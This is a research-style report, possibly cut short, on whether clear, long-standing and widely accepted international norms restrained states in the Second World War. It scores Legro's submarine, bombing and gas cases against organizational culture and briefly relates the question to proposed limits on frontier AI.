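# Do clear, long-standing and widely accepted norms restrain states? Specificity, durability and concordance, from the Second World War to AI

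## The claim and its terms

Between the two world wars, governments condemned three ways of fighting: sinking merchant and passenger ships by submarine without warning, bombing civilians from the air, and using poison gas. The three prohibitions had very different fates in the Second World War. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning, and within a year neither navy was keeping to the submarine rules. The rules on bombing lasted somewhat longer. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that September, but Britain and Germany kept off each other's cities for months and only gave this up in the course of 1940. Gas is the odd case. The main European belligerents had stocks of it, and between them the ban held to the end, in a war in which they held back from very little else. (Italy had used gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier,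 and Japan used it in China, so this was restraint between particular enemies.)

Condemnation alone cannot explain the difference, since governments had condemned all three. One possible explanation is that some of the rules were stronger than others. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro made this idea testable by proposing to judge an international norm's strength by how clear it is, how long it has lasted and survived challenge, and how widely states accept it. He hypothesized that norms which are strong in these ways produce more restraint, but the hypothesis did badly in his own test. Writers on arms control and cyber conflict, and lately on AI, often treat it as established.

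### Norm, restraint, robustness

In this report, a norm is a shared understanding of how actors ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. This is close to the usual definition in political science. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and they emphasize the "ought". States that behave alike share a norm only if behaving differently would be grounds for disapproval.

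Treaties and norms do not always match. States sometimes sign a treaty that few of them feel bound by, and they sometimes hold each other to unwritten standards.

Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, an entry in a political science reference work, add that people follow a norm when they expect others both to comply with it and to approve of complying. This condition matters a good deal in war because countries that are trying to destroy each other tend not to expect the other side to comply.

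Restraint means not using a means of force that a state has or could have, or not building a capability that it could build. An army that has no gas and could not make any is not showing restraint when it fights without gas. The definition leaves out motive, so a government is restrained whether it withholds gas because it finds gas abhorrent or because it fears retaliation. The difficulty is finding out which motive led a government to hold back.

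Norm robustness is the strength of a norm, measured independently of whether actors obeyed it in the case to be explained. Finnemore and Sikkink take from Legro the point that norms are "continuous, rather than dichotomous", so it is more useful to ask how strong the norm against bombing cities was in 1939 than whether there was one.

### The three criteria

Specificity is how simple, clear and commonly understood the line between allowed and forbidden conduct is. Legro assesses it by asking whether the rule is simple or has many conditions and exceptions, and whether the states concerned disagree about what it means and how to carry it out. Specificity therefore depends on the readers as well as the text, so a short rule that every foreign ministry interprets differently has low specificity.

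Durability is how long the norm has been in effect and how well it has held up under violations and challenges. Assessing it means asking whether the rule has long had legitimacy, and whether other states protested and punished violations, which would reinforce the rule, or ignored them. A norm's age is weaker evidence of durability if it has never been challenged than if it has survived a few challenges, because a rule that nobody has wanted to break has not been tested.

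Concordance is how widely states accept the norm in treaties and diplomacy, and with how few reservations. Legro looks at whether governments agree on the rule when they discuss it, and whether they have staked their reputations on it by ratifying it publicly. He also looks for signs of weak commitment, such as qualifications attached to a signature, special favors demanded in return for joining, and preparations in case the rule fails.

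A norm can meet one criterion and fail another. If a town sets a 20-mile-an-hour limit on a street where people have always driven at 30, the new rule is very specific, because drivers can check their speed on the dial. But it has no durability yet, and it has little concordance if half the residents have signed a petition against it. Drivers have accepted the rule "Drive with care" for as long as there have been cars, so it has durability and concordance, but it is so vague that after a collision both drivers may sincerely believe they followed it.

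The example also suggests why the criteria may be hard to satisfy together. Everyone can agree to "drive with care" partly because it commits nobody to a specific speed. Diplomats know that vague wording attracts signatures, so a long list of signatures under a vague text may be due more to the wording than to real agreement. Legro's scheme has no fixed weights for the criteria, so ranking a precise rule with few adherents against a vague one with many takes judgment, and two careful people could rank them differently.

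*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) studied open disputes over norms and separated arguments about whether a norm applies to a given case from arguments about whether its core claim is valid. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their validity, but they stayed robust through arguments about application as long as those arguments did not become permanent. If this is right, Legro's question about specificity needs careful handling. Disagreement among states over how to apply a rule lowers its specificity score, but the norm may still be robust, since people rarely argue about how to apply a rule they consider void.

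### Why obedience cannot be the measure

Saying that European armies did not use gas on each other because the norm against it was strong explains nothing if "strong" only means that the armies obeyed it. The same reasoning would attribute the submarine war to the weakness of the submarine rules. If armies had used gas and submarines had kept to the rules, we could have called the gas norm weak and the submarine rules strong, so no war could ever count as evidence against the claim.

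The solution is to measure the norm before the case and from other material. Citing Legro, Finnemore and Sikkink explicitly separate the existence and strength of a norm from the change in behavior it is supposed to produce. They look instead at what people say. Because norms carry a sense of what ought to be done, people who depart from them tend to justify themselves, and those justifications leave records. Their example is the American insistence in the 1990s on keeping land mines in South Korea. American officials kept explaining why Korea was a special case, which they would have had no need to do if they had not recognized an emerging norm against mines. A measure based on compliance would have missed that norm, because the United States went on using the mines.

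Not everyone measures robustness this way. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, in work that Dal Mastio and Panizza summarize, use four indicators:

- concordance, meaning acceptance in treaties and in what states say
- the reactions of third parties to violations
- compliance
- implementation, meaning how far institutions have built the norm into their own rules

This seems reasonable for their question, which is whether a norm is holding up or eroding over time, since widespread violation can be a sign of erosion even when everybody praises the norm. It doesn't work for testing whether strong norms cause restraint, because restraint would then be part of both the cause and the effect. Scholars also dispute the use of compliance to study erosion. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, call it a misconception that compliance is the best way to tell whether a norm is under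 challenge. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review of the field, finds that assessments of robustness vary widely with the concepts behind them and have often led to competing conclusions. Scholars who disagree about whether strong norms work may therefore mean different things by "strong".

Legro's own measure is also imperfect, because it counts a norm's record of past violations toward durability. This isn't circular, provided that the past behavior came before the case one wants to explain, but it can mislead. If armies find a weapon nearly useless, they will seldom use it, and the rule against it will build up a long and almost spotless record and score high on durability. In the next war they will again leave the weapon in storage. Durability and restraint will then go together even though the norm had no effect, and one would have to examine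 the reasons for the restraint to tell the difference.

### The hypothesis and two rivals

The hypothesis is that the more specific, durable and concordant a norm is, the more restraint states will show in the conduct it covers.

The claim is that, other things equal, more robust norms restrain states more. A single case of a government breaking or keeping a rule does not refute or confirm it. Evidence against it would be a pattern in which governments break the more robust norms early and keep the weaker ones, or in which robustness and restraint are only weakly related.

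Even if the hypothesis is true, it cannot explain why two states, such as Britain and Germany, would behave differently under the same prohibition. Robustness, as Legro defines it, belongs to the rule, so the prohibition's clarity and age are the same for every state in the war. A difference in behaviour has to come from something that varies between the countries, and both of the main rival hypotheses are based on factors that do.

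Organizational culture means the beliefs within an organization, here a military service, about the right way to do its work. If this explanation is right, a navy that sees submarines as raiders of merchant shipping will prepare and press for such a campaign regardless of treaties. A navy that sees them as support for the battle fleet will be slow to start attacking merchant ships, even after the enemy has done so.

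According to the strategic advantage explanation, states break a norm when they expect a net military or political gain. On this view, the belligerents did not use gas because each expected to lose more from retaliation than it would gain by using gas first, and they would have made the same choice under a vaguer or newer rule.

These explanations overlap. An air force's beliefs about what bombers are for will affect its estimate of what bombing would gain, and a government that expects a violation to outrage neutral countries is including the norm in its calculation of gains and losses. But the explanations make different predictions often enough to be worth comparing. Legro compared them, chiefly norm robustness and organizational culture, across eight wartime choices about submarines, bombing and gas. He found that organizational culture predicted these choices well, while robustness predicted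 them poorly.

Legro rejects the skeptics' view that international norms have little influence as firmly as he rejects the enthusiasts' view. He holds that norms matter, though not always in the ways or to the extent that their proponents have argued. A military service's culture is itself a set of shared beliefs about proper conduct, so one might say he found that the important norms are those taught within the services rather than those negotiated between states. Even then, it would not follow that diplomats get more restraint by drafting clearer rules.

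### From hypothesis to "finding"

Legro's result went against the hypothesis, which is nonetheless often reported as his finding. Published texts show part of the change from hypothesis to supposed finding.

Finnemore and Sikkink, writing a year after Legro, addressed the complaint that research on norms offered no hypotheses about which norms would be influential. They collected several from the literature and described them as ideas that future research could test and elaborate. One was that norms are more likely to be effective if they are clear and specific, or if they have been around for a while and survived numerous challenges. Their footnotes to this claim cite Legro, the legal scholar Thomas Franck and others. The list is accurate as a list of hypotheses, but a reader who sees only that sentence, with Legro's name under it, will probably assume that Legro found it to be true.

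*Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace* (Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues, 2022), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, quotes the same sentence without calling it a hypothesis. It simply states that norms are more likely to succeed in their early stage when they are clear and specific. The report then advises the United States to begin with simple and absolute prohibitions, such as a complete ban on cyber attacks against critical infrastructure, partly because simpler norms are more likely to spread and become established.

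The advice may well be good, but it concerns a different outcome. Spreading a norm, establishing it, and restraining a government that would benefit from breaking it are three separate things. A simple slogan could plausibly help a great deal with the first while doing nothing for the last. Mazarr and colleagues look most closely at two historical models, the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 and the ban on antipersonnel land mines, and regard both as at least apparent successes. Studying successes can show what successful norms have in common, but showing that failed norms lacked those features requires cases of failure, such as the submarine rules of 1939.

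The same expectation appears in work on AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), discussing whether states could restrain military uses of AI, puts clear lines first among the conditions under which arms control is more likely to succeed. Proposals have since become more ambitious. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how states might limit the development of the most advanced systems, and calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union perhaps the closest precedent. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the global deficit in AI governance as the absence of red lines, above all against AI that nobody could control or contain.

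States that negotiate such rules usually have to trade precise wording against wide agreement, so they need to know which properties of a rule matter most. A new rule has no record of durability, and drafters can at most tie it to an older one, as the political scientist Richard Price argues happened when the ban on chemical weapons drew support from the existing prohibition of poison. If clear rules restrain states, a negotiator should be willing to lose some signatories to get precise wording. If restraint depends instead on how armed services and laboratories think about their own work, the negotiator would do better to put more effort into training, doctrine and planning, and less into the wording.

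## Theory: why clarity, age and agreement should produce restraint, and why they might not

A negotiator who must choose between precise wording and a long list of signatories needs some idea of how each would affect a government at war. Legro's hypothesis predicts that stronger norms will go with more restraint, but doesn't explain why. The explanations come from bargaining theory and from legal scholars who have asked why states obey international law. Their arguments are most developed for clarity, so this section starts there.

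### Specificity

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered how enemies who cannot negotiate might still settle on limits to a war. Both may prefer a limited war to an unlimited one, but many limits are possible, and neither side will keep to one unless it expects the other to recognize the same one. They need a focal point, a limit conspicuous enough for both to settle on without negotiating. Schelling's example was poison gas. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. The belligerents of the Second World War might have used gas only against soldiers, only in defense or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer to both sides. But neither side could have guessed which limit the other had in mind, whereas both could understand "no gas" without explanation.

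Schelling also proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if all their answers match. They can limit the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use or anything else, in as much detail as they like. Schelling predicted that people who chose a simple all-or-nothing limit would match others, while those who wrote something more refined would match few or none, however sensible their proposals were.

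Schelling's analysis supports a narrower claim than Legro's hypothesis. Schelling said it gives a better idea of where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement between enemies, but does not estimate how likely they are to reach one. If one side expects to do better in a war without limits, a conspicuous limit will not restrain it.

Clarity still matters after enemies have settled on a limit, because each has to judge whether the other is keeping to it. A repeated game shows how much clarity matters. Suppose two states face each other over many periods. In each period, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both violate the limit. If only one violates it, that state gets 5 and the other gets less than 1. Each state values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now (the discount factor). Any perceived violation ends restraint for good. That last assumption is harsh, but Schelling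 had a similar worry, that enemies who fail to coordinate at the first attempt may not find another limit.

If the rule is perfectly clear, restraint is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 and so on, which adds up to 30. A state that violates the rule gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, for a discounted total of 5 + 9 = 14, so both states do better to hold back.

Now suppose that the rule is unclear, and that in each period there is a probability e that one side mistakes lawful conduct for a violation. With probability 1 − e the states enter the next period as before. With probability e they enter permanent mutual violation, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of restraint, V, is therefore

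V = 3 + 0.9[(1 − e)V + 10e], which gives V = (3 + 9e)/(0.1 + 0.9e).

| Probability of a mistake per period (e) | Value of restraint (V) | Value of violating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 20.5 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 14 |

Restraint is worth more than violating as long as 3 + 9e is greater than 14 × (0.1 + 0.9e), or 1.4 + 12.6e. This holds for e below 1.6/3.6, or about 0.44. Above that threshold a state does better to violate at once, although both states would prefer lasting restraint. Below it they have good reason to hold back, but restraint still ends by mistake, after 1/e periods on average. At e = 0.1 that is ten periods. Vagueness therefore does a lot of damage well before it makes restraint irrational. (Whether misperception in fact ended restraint between 1939 and 1945 is a question for the archives.)

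Real governments sometimes retaliate for a while and then stop. If retaliation lasts five periods and restraint then resumes, restraint at e = 0.1 is worth 24.6 instead of 20.5, because a mistake no longer ends restraint permanently. But a deliberate violation is also worth more, 21.8 instead of 14, so the states can tolerate less vagueness before violating becomes the better choice, and the threshold for e falls from 0.44 to 0.36.

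In the game, an unclear rule causes false alarms. It can also give cover to a government that wants to cheat, the problem that concerned the legal scholar Thomas Franck in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*. Franck calls a rule determinate if its text conveys a clear message. When a rule is indeterminate, governments have more trouble knowing what it requires, and they can justify noncompliance more easily by interpreting it permissively. Few governments want other states to see them obviously violating a generally recognized rule, so a determinate rule should constrain them more.

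Franck's main example comes from the 1980s, when Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, partly over the mining of its harbors. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except in domestic matters "as determined by the United States". Read literally, this exception allowed the American government to declare the mining a domestic matter and end the case. Its lawyers never tried this. They used other defenses, all of which the Court rejected, and the United States lost. In Franck's view, the word "domestic" was too clear for any lawyer to apply it to Nicaraguan harbors in court. The case is good evidence that clear words limit what governments are willing to argue, but weaker evidence that they limit what governments do, since the mines had already been laid by then.

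*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats precision as one of three dimensions on which international rules can be more or less like law. The other two are obligation (whether the rule legally binds states) and delegation (whether third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply it). A precise rule leaves little room for reasonable interpretation. Within a country, a vague rule may work well because courts decide what it means, as American judges have done case by case with the antitrust law against "conspiracies in restraint of trade". Between states there is usually no such court, so the governments that a vague rule binds also interpret it. This makes precision more valuable in international law than in domestic law, and presumably most valuable in war, when the only other interpreter may be the enemy.

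However, a precise rule is not necessarily more constraining than a general one, as Abbott and colleagues point out in a footnote. Drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour may slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly", but they will not slow down for a limit of 55. Drafters can also use precise wording to create exceptions and loopholes.

The law on mercenaries is the standard example. States negotiated it between 1974 and 1977 as Article 47 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, no state opposed condemning mercenaries, but the definition was a major concern from the beginning. The definition they adopted has six conditions. A mercenary is someone who

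- was specially recruited to fight in an armed conflict
- takes a direct part in the hostilities
- fights essentially for private gain, for much more than regular soldiers of similar rank earn
- is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory it controls
- is not a member of a party's armed forces
- is not on official duty for the armed forces of another state.

A fighter must meet every condition to count as a mercenary, so a government can keep a hired foreigner outside the definition by enlisting him in its army. Scheimer, in a law review article, argues that private military companies can easily avoid some of the conditions. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the definition excludes almost every well-known modern case, including typical employees of Russia's Wagner Group and of the former American firm Blackwater. The political scientist Sarah Percy, in the abstract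 of a talk for the University of Alberta's *Subaltern Voices Series* (2007), described the loopholes as so bad that nobody had ever used the law to control mercenaries.

Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, argues that the norm against mercenaries was strong and that its influence produced the treaty's flaws. States tried to write down exactly what they found objectionable about mercenaries, and ended up with a definition that few fighters met. If Percy is right, the flaws don't show that states wanted a weak law, and anyone who judged the norm by the treaty alone would have underrated it.

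The mercenary case also shows that "clear" can mean simple, like Schelling's limits, or detailed, like Franck's favorite determinate text, the definition of the continental shelf in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. That definition uses the thickness of sedimentary rocks and a distance from the line where the sea is 2,500 meters deep. Lawyers and surveyors with years to argue can apply such a formula, but two enemies could hardly coordinate on it by guessing. Legro's criterion includes simplicity, so it is closer to Schelling's meaning, and by that criterion adding detail to a treaty may make a norm less specific.

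Simple rules come under pressure when they produce results that people find unjust. Franck's earlier article *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) discusses an East German who hijacked a Polish airliner to West Berlin. The treaties against hijacking made no exception for sympathetic hijackers. An American judge tried the man in Berlin with a local jury, which acquitted him of hijacking and convicted him only of taking a hostage. The judge released him after the nine months he had already served. Governments also sought exceptions when they negotiated the 1979 convention against hostage-taking. Several delegations wanted to protect only "innocent" hostages, and Tanzania proposed an exemption for recognized liberation movements. Simple rules in war are likely to face the same pressure, because belligerents will find sympathetic cases of their own, such as a reprisal or a last-ditch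 defense.

### Durability

An older rule may produce more restraint because it has more precedent behind it. Schelling argued that tradition is the essence of limits in war, because a limit has authority only if each side expects the other to respect it, and those expectations rest largely on past conduct. In his view, nuclear weapons differ from other weapons mainly because of a powerful tradition that they are different. Governments can deliberately strengthen or erode that tradition. Schelling suggested that an agreement to suspend nuclear tests would strengthen it, while using nuclear explosives to move earth in construction projects would erode it.

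In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling traced the tradition of not using nuclear weapons largely to the Korean War, which the United States fought without them. A government that wanted to be free to use them later would have had a strong reason to use them in Korea, even without military need. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson cited nineteen years of non-use when explaining why a decision to use nuclear weapons would be so grave, and Schelling remarked that the nineteen years were part of what made it grave.

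Habit involves less calculation. If an army has gone decades without using a weapon, its officers may have no plans or training for using it, and perhaps nobody will suggest it in a crisis. This is plausible, but it supports Legro's hypothesis less than it seems to, because such habits belong to armed services and differ between them. A habit of restraint may therefore be better evidence for the influence of organizational culture than for the strength of the norm.

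The third mechanism is punishment. Franck compares old rules to the beams of an old house, which people hesitate to remove because the whole structure may rest on them. When a state breaks such a rule, other states tend to defend it. After Iranian militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, with their government's encouragement, the UN Security Council unanimously defended diplomatic immunity, as did the International Court of Justice. Neither would consider Iran's argument that the embassy had helped the Shah's secret police. The response did not free the hostages, who were held until January 1981, so its main effect must have been on other governments that might have considered something similar.

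Schelling and Legro seem to disagree about what a violation does to an old norm. Legro treats a norm's survival after violations as a sign of durability, while Schelling thought the first use of nuclear weapons might remove the main inhibition on using them again. Whether a norm survives a violation probably depends on whether anyone will defend it afterwards. Nearly every government has diplomats abroad and an interest in defending their immunity. A tacit limit between two enemies has no outside supporters whom they must listen to, and one violation may show each of them that the other no longer accepts it.

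A rule's age is little evidence of its strength if nobody has tested it. Suppose a government breaks a strong rule on 5 percent of the occasions when it is seriously tempted, and a weak rule on half of them. After ten temptations, the strong rule has a 60 percent chance of a clean record and the weak rule about a 0.1 percent chance, so a clean record is excellent evidence of strength. After one temptation, the chances are 95 and 50 percent, so a clean record is only weak evidence. If there has been no temptation, both rules are certain to have a clean record, whatever their age. The evidence therefore depends on the number of temptations, which is much harder for historians to count than years. Franck, who thinks that old rules do exert a pull, adds that their age commands respect "not always deservedly".

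### Concordance

Wide acceptance of a rule might restrain a government by making a violation more damaging to it. If a government breaks a rule it has publicly ratified, its reputation may suffer, and other governments may doubt its word on other matters. Third parties may also punish it directly, by protesting, cutting off trade or joining the other side. According to Abbott and colleagues, legal obligation helps them do this, because injured states can make legal claims and take proportionate countermeasures, and a government accused of a breach can no longer defend itself by citing its interests alone.

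In the repeated game, if neutral countries reduce a violator's payoff by 1, violating yields 13 instead of 14, and restraint remains the better choice up to e = 0.63 instead of 0.44. But this assumes that neutral countries can tell real violations from apparent ones. If they are as confused as the enemy, and an innocent state also loses 1 with every mistake, the threshold rises only to 0.46. Outside support therefore strengthens a vague rule much less than a clear one.

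Reputation may also matter little to a government in a major war. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling noted that the belligerents of the Second World War kept to the Geneva rules, including those on prisoners, to a remarkable extent, although some of their governments had virtually no moral scruples. For most of them, a charge of violating the conventions would have been a minor public relations problem. Schelling's explanation was that each side kept to the rules so that the other would too. He treated the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the treaty against gas, as an agreement that both sides could keep if they chose, and denied that it explained by itself why neither used gas. If he is right, the enemy's acceptance of a rule matters far more than a hundred other signatures, unless a belligerent needs something from the other countries that signed. A treaty would still provide ready-made terms, which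 enemies have little opportunity to draft during a war.

Signatures are also an uncertain guide to acceptance. Legro warned that repeated reaffirmation of a norm can be a sign of weakness, since governments have less reason to keep endorsing a rule that nobody doubts. A series of declarations may reflect growing support or the signatories' worries about each other. Even a binding treaty may commit states to less than it seems to. According to Abbott and colleagues, most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A government about to fight for its survival could easily meet this condition.

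### Trade-offs among the criteria

Precise terms can deter states from signing a treaty. Abbott and colleagues observe that states may find precise commitments unacceptable where they dispute a norm and guard their autonomy, and that vague treaty language is usually deliberate rather than the result of bad drafting. In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, the parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not define an effective measure. Some of the nuclear powers, whose signatures mattered most, would probably not have signed a stricter text.

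Widmaier and Glanville, in *The benefits of norm ambiguity*, go further and argue that ambiguity can help with consensus, flexibility and even compliance. Their example is the responsibility to protect, a principle UN members endorsed in 2005, under which other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Whether this example supports their argument depends on how well the principle has worked, which scholars dispute. *The Responsibility to Protect Turns Ten* (2015) describes how a controversial and indeterminate concept became an established norm that states use almost habitually. The title of Fowler (2023), *Strong Brand, Weak Norm*, states the opposite view. Both could be partly right, since diplomats can repeatedly invoke a principle in resolutions without sending anyone to stop a massacre. In Paddon Rhoads and Welsh's (2019) framework for protection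 norms, ambiguity makes open disputes over a norm more likely. Governments that sign a vague text may only be postponing their disagreement, perhaps until fighting starts if the text is a rule of war.

Precise rules may also become outdated faster. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers set a rule's content in advance ("no faster than 55 miles an hour"), while a court gives a standard its content after people have acted ("no driving at an unreasonable speed"). Because lawmakers cannot foresee every case, a rule may cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats level of detail separately, so a rule can be simple and a standard complex.

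New technology makes the mismatch worse. A limit on a weapon's caliber or range, or on the computing power used to train an AI system, can be exact when it is signed but miss the dangerous cases a few years later. The earlier 1958 definition of the continental shelf avoided this problem by extending the shelf to whatever depth technology allowed a state to exploit. Franck grants that this vagueness let the rule adapt as technology advanced, but complains that in a sense it established no rule at all.

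Standards work best when someone with authority can decide what they require, which is hard to arrange in war. If a treaty forbids "excessive" bombing, no court will rule before the next raid, so the enemy will judge what is excessive, probably from poor information, and respond accordingly. In the repeated game, a standard without a court has a high e. A precise rule has a lower e, but states may have to amend it every few years, and each amendment reopens the bargaining and replaces a line that has some history with a new one.

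States can sometimes agree on general commitments first and make them precise later. In 1985 they adopted a convention on the ozone layer whose substantive commitments were mostly general exhortations, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which Abbott and colleagues describe as quite precise and elaborate. The parties could keep negotiating in the meantime, but enemies who discover in the first week of a war that they interpret a vague rule differently may not be able to negotiate at all.

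## Comparing cases: eight wartime choices scored against the criteria

The submarine rules were open to this kind of dispute because they protected merchant ships without defining them. They were also old, and nearly fifty states had accepted them. The gas ban was almost the reverse, since it was clear but had a poor record. This contrast makes the interwar prohibitions a useful test of Legro's hypothesis. If clarity, age and acceptance had all gone together, comparing the rules could not have shown which of the three mattered.

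### The rules and their strength

The submarine rules took their final form in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Article 22 (text on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database) required submarines to follow the law that already applied to surface warships. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather allowed and land or another ship was close by. The submarine was exempt from these duties if the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

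Most of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936. Its submarine rules stayed in force without limit of time, according to the Polish government's *Proces-Verbal*, the official Polish text of a protocol that governments signed in London that November. The protocol repeated the rules word for word and invited every other state to join. By July 1938, eleven states had signed it and 37 more had acceded, according to Hansard (1938), the record of debates in the British Parliament. These 48 states included Germany and landlocked Switzerland, which appears in the UK government's *Submarine Warfare 1936 Status list*.

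Legro rated the concordance of these rules very high and their durability high. Navies had stopped and searched merchant ships under similar rules long before there were submarines. Other states had also defended the rules against serious challenges. Germany broke them in the First World War, and the United States gave this as a main reason for joining the war against it. When unidentified submarines (in fact mostly Italian) attacked shipping during the Spanish Civil War, Britain, France and seven other states agreed at Nyon in 1937 to hunt them down.

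The submarine rules were only medium in specificity. A merchant ship might carry a gun for self-defense, sail in a convoy under naval escort, or radio a submarine's position to the nearest warship. The text did not settle whether such a ship still counted as a merchant ship or had begun to resist. In a war between naval powers, a large share of shipping would do at least one of these things.

The gas ban was much simpler. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states undertook not to use poisonous gases in war at all, though they could still make and store them. Legro rated the ban's specificity very high and its concordance medium. The United States and Japan had signed without ratifying, and Britain and France had reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first or had not joined the protocol.

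Durability is harder to rate. An 1899 declaration against gas shells had failed completely in the First World War. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 although it had ratified the Protocol. Other states imposed economic sanctions in response to the invasion rather than to the use of gas, and lifted them within months of the Italian victory. Legro's table rates the durability of the norm against gas as low, while his text calls it mixed.

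There was hardly a rule on bombing to rate. A commission of jurists from six countries drew up rules of air warfare at The Hague in 1923, but no government ratified them. The rules would have banned bombing to terrorize civilians and allowed it against military objectives, including arms factories and transport lines that served military purposes. Such targets are often in cities, so the protection the rules offered civilians depended heavily on how much harm to people nearby was acceptable. A disarmament conference in the early 1930s failed to produce anything better. By 1939 Italian, German and Japanese aircraft had bombed civilians in Ethiopia, Spain and China.

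Legro rated bombing low on all three criteria. The concordance rating is debatable, because the Assembly of the League of Nations unanimously declared the intentional bombing of civilians illegal in September 1938, though Germany, Italy and Japan had all left the League by then.

| Rule | Specificity | Durability | Concordance | Prediction from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Medium | High | Very high | Adherence |
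| Gas | Very high | Low | Medium | Mixed |
| Bombing | Low | Low | Low | Violation |

The last column gives the criteria roughly equal weight, so the submarine rules rank as the strongest of the three norms. The hypothesis therefore predicts that states would have been most reluctant to break them.

### Eight choices

Legro counted each country's choice under one of the rules as a separate case. Three cases concern submarines, three gas and two bombing, and Britain and Germany appear under all three rules. Taking every case from the same war keeps the governments and their stakes largely constant across the rules. Including more than one country under each rule shows whether states facing the same norm made the same choice.

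He left out the American bombing of Japan, and there is a good case for doing so. Japan had been bombing Chinese cities since 1937, and the limits on bombing in Europe had collapsed before the United States entered the war. An American decision to bomb cities is therefore little evidence of whether the United States would have broken a limit that others were keeping. The submarine rules were more intact in the Pacific, so the American decision to attack Japanese merchant ships without warning, made within hours of Pearl Harbor, is better evidence.

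Legro tried to explain whether each state wanted to keep to a rule or break it, not what its forces ended up doing. The two can differ because even when two governments both prefer restraint, it may still break down through an accident or a misread attack. Legro therefore counted a state that broke a rule only in retaliation as adhering to it. For example, British submarines began attacking without warning in 1940, but Britain counts as adhering to the submarine rules because Germany had broken them first.

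This is a sensible way to treat rules that rest on reciprocity. The reservations to the Geneva Protocol explicitly allowed gas in retaliation, so a government that answered gas with gas would not have broken its promise. But a government that retaliates may act exactly like one that was waiting for an excuse. Telling them apart requires evidence of what officials wanted before the enemy acted, and historians who read that evidence differently will record different outcomes.

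### Measuring a military's culture

As with norms, Legro needed a measure of culture that did not depend on wartime conduct. He used prewar material, such as planning papers, regulations, exercises and the recollections of officers, to work out which ways of fighting each service regarded as its proper business. He predicted violation if a service's prewar beliefs favored the prohibited form of warfare, and adherence if they opposed it.

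The Royal Air Force had existed as a separate service since 1918, and its leaders believed that bombing an enemy's homeland could decide a war. The German air force gave more weight to supporting the army. Culture therefore predicts that Britain would want to break the limits on bombing and Germany would want to keep them, although the same weak norm covered both. The pattern was reversed in the navies. German officers thought of the submarine as a weapon against trade, while British and American admirals built their plans around battleships and gave submarines a supporting role.

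*Cooperation under Fire* (Legro 1995), a book on the same three limits, gives the fuller historical evidence, from German, British, American and Soviet documents. Legro argues that the beliefs and customs of military bureaucracies shaped what governments wanted, and explain it better than either the balance of power or international norms.

Coding a culture takes more judgment than coding a treaty. Anyone can count the states that joined the London protocol, but a large navy's papers contain different views, and a scholar has to decide which ones represent the service. A scholar working fifty years later also knows what the navy went on to do, which may influence that decision. Using only prewar documents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

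### The scores

A prediction scores 1 point if it matches the outcome, ½ if it partly matches, and 0 if it is wrong. A prediction of "mixed" therefore scores ½ whether the state followed the norm or violated it.

| Case | Robustness predicts | Culture predicts | Outcome | Robustness | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, Britain | Adherence | Adherence | Adherence | 1 | 1 |
| Submarines, Germany | Adherence | Violation | Violation | 0 | 1 |
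| Submarines, United States | Adherence | Adherence | Violation | 0 | 0 |
| Bombing, Britain | Violation | Violation | Violation | 1 | 1 |
| Bombing, Germany | Violation | Adherence | Adherence | 0 | 1 |
| Gas, three countries | Mixed | Adherence | Adherence in all three | 1½ | 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **3½** | **7** |

Norm robustness scores 3.5 out of 8 and organizational culture scores 7. The submarine rules are the main evidence against the robustness hypothesis. They were the strongest of the three norms by Legro's criteria, yet two of the three states preferred to break them, while all three preferred to keep the gas ban, which looked weaker.

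The cultural explanation fails in only one case, that of the American navy, whose attachment to the battleship should have made it slow to attack merchant ships. Japan was an island empire that depended on imported oil, food and ore, so American planners had an obvious strategic reason to attack its shipping.

### How demanding was the test?

Whether 3.5 is a bad score and 7 a good one depends on what cruder methods would have scored. The calculations from here on are this report's own, but they use Legro's ratings, outcomes and scoring rule.

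The robustness index does worse than two methods that require no knowledge of norms or armed services. Predicting adherence in every case would score 5, and predicting "mixed" in every case would score 4.

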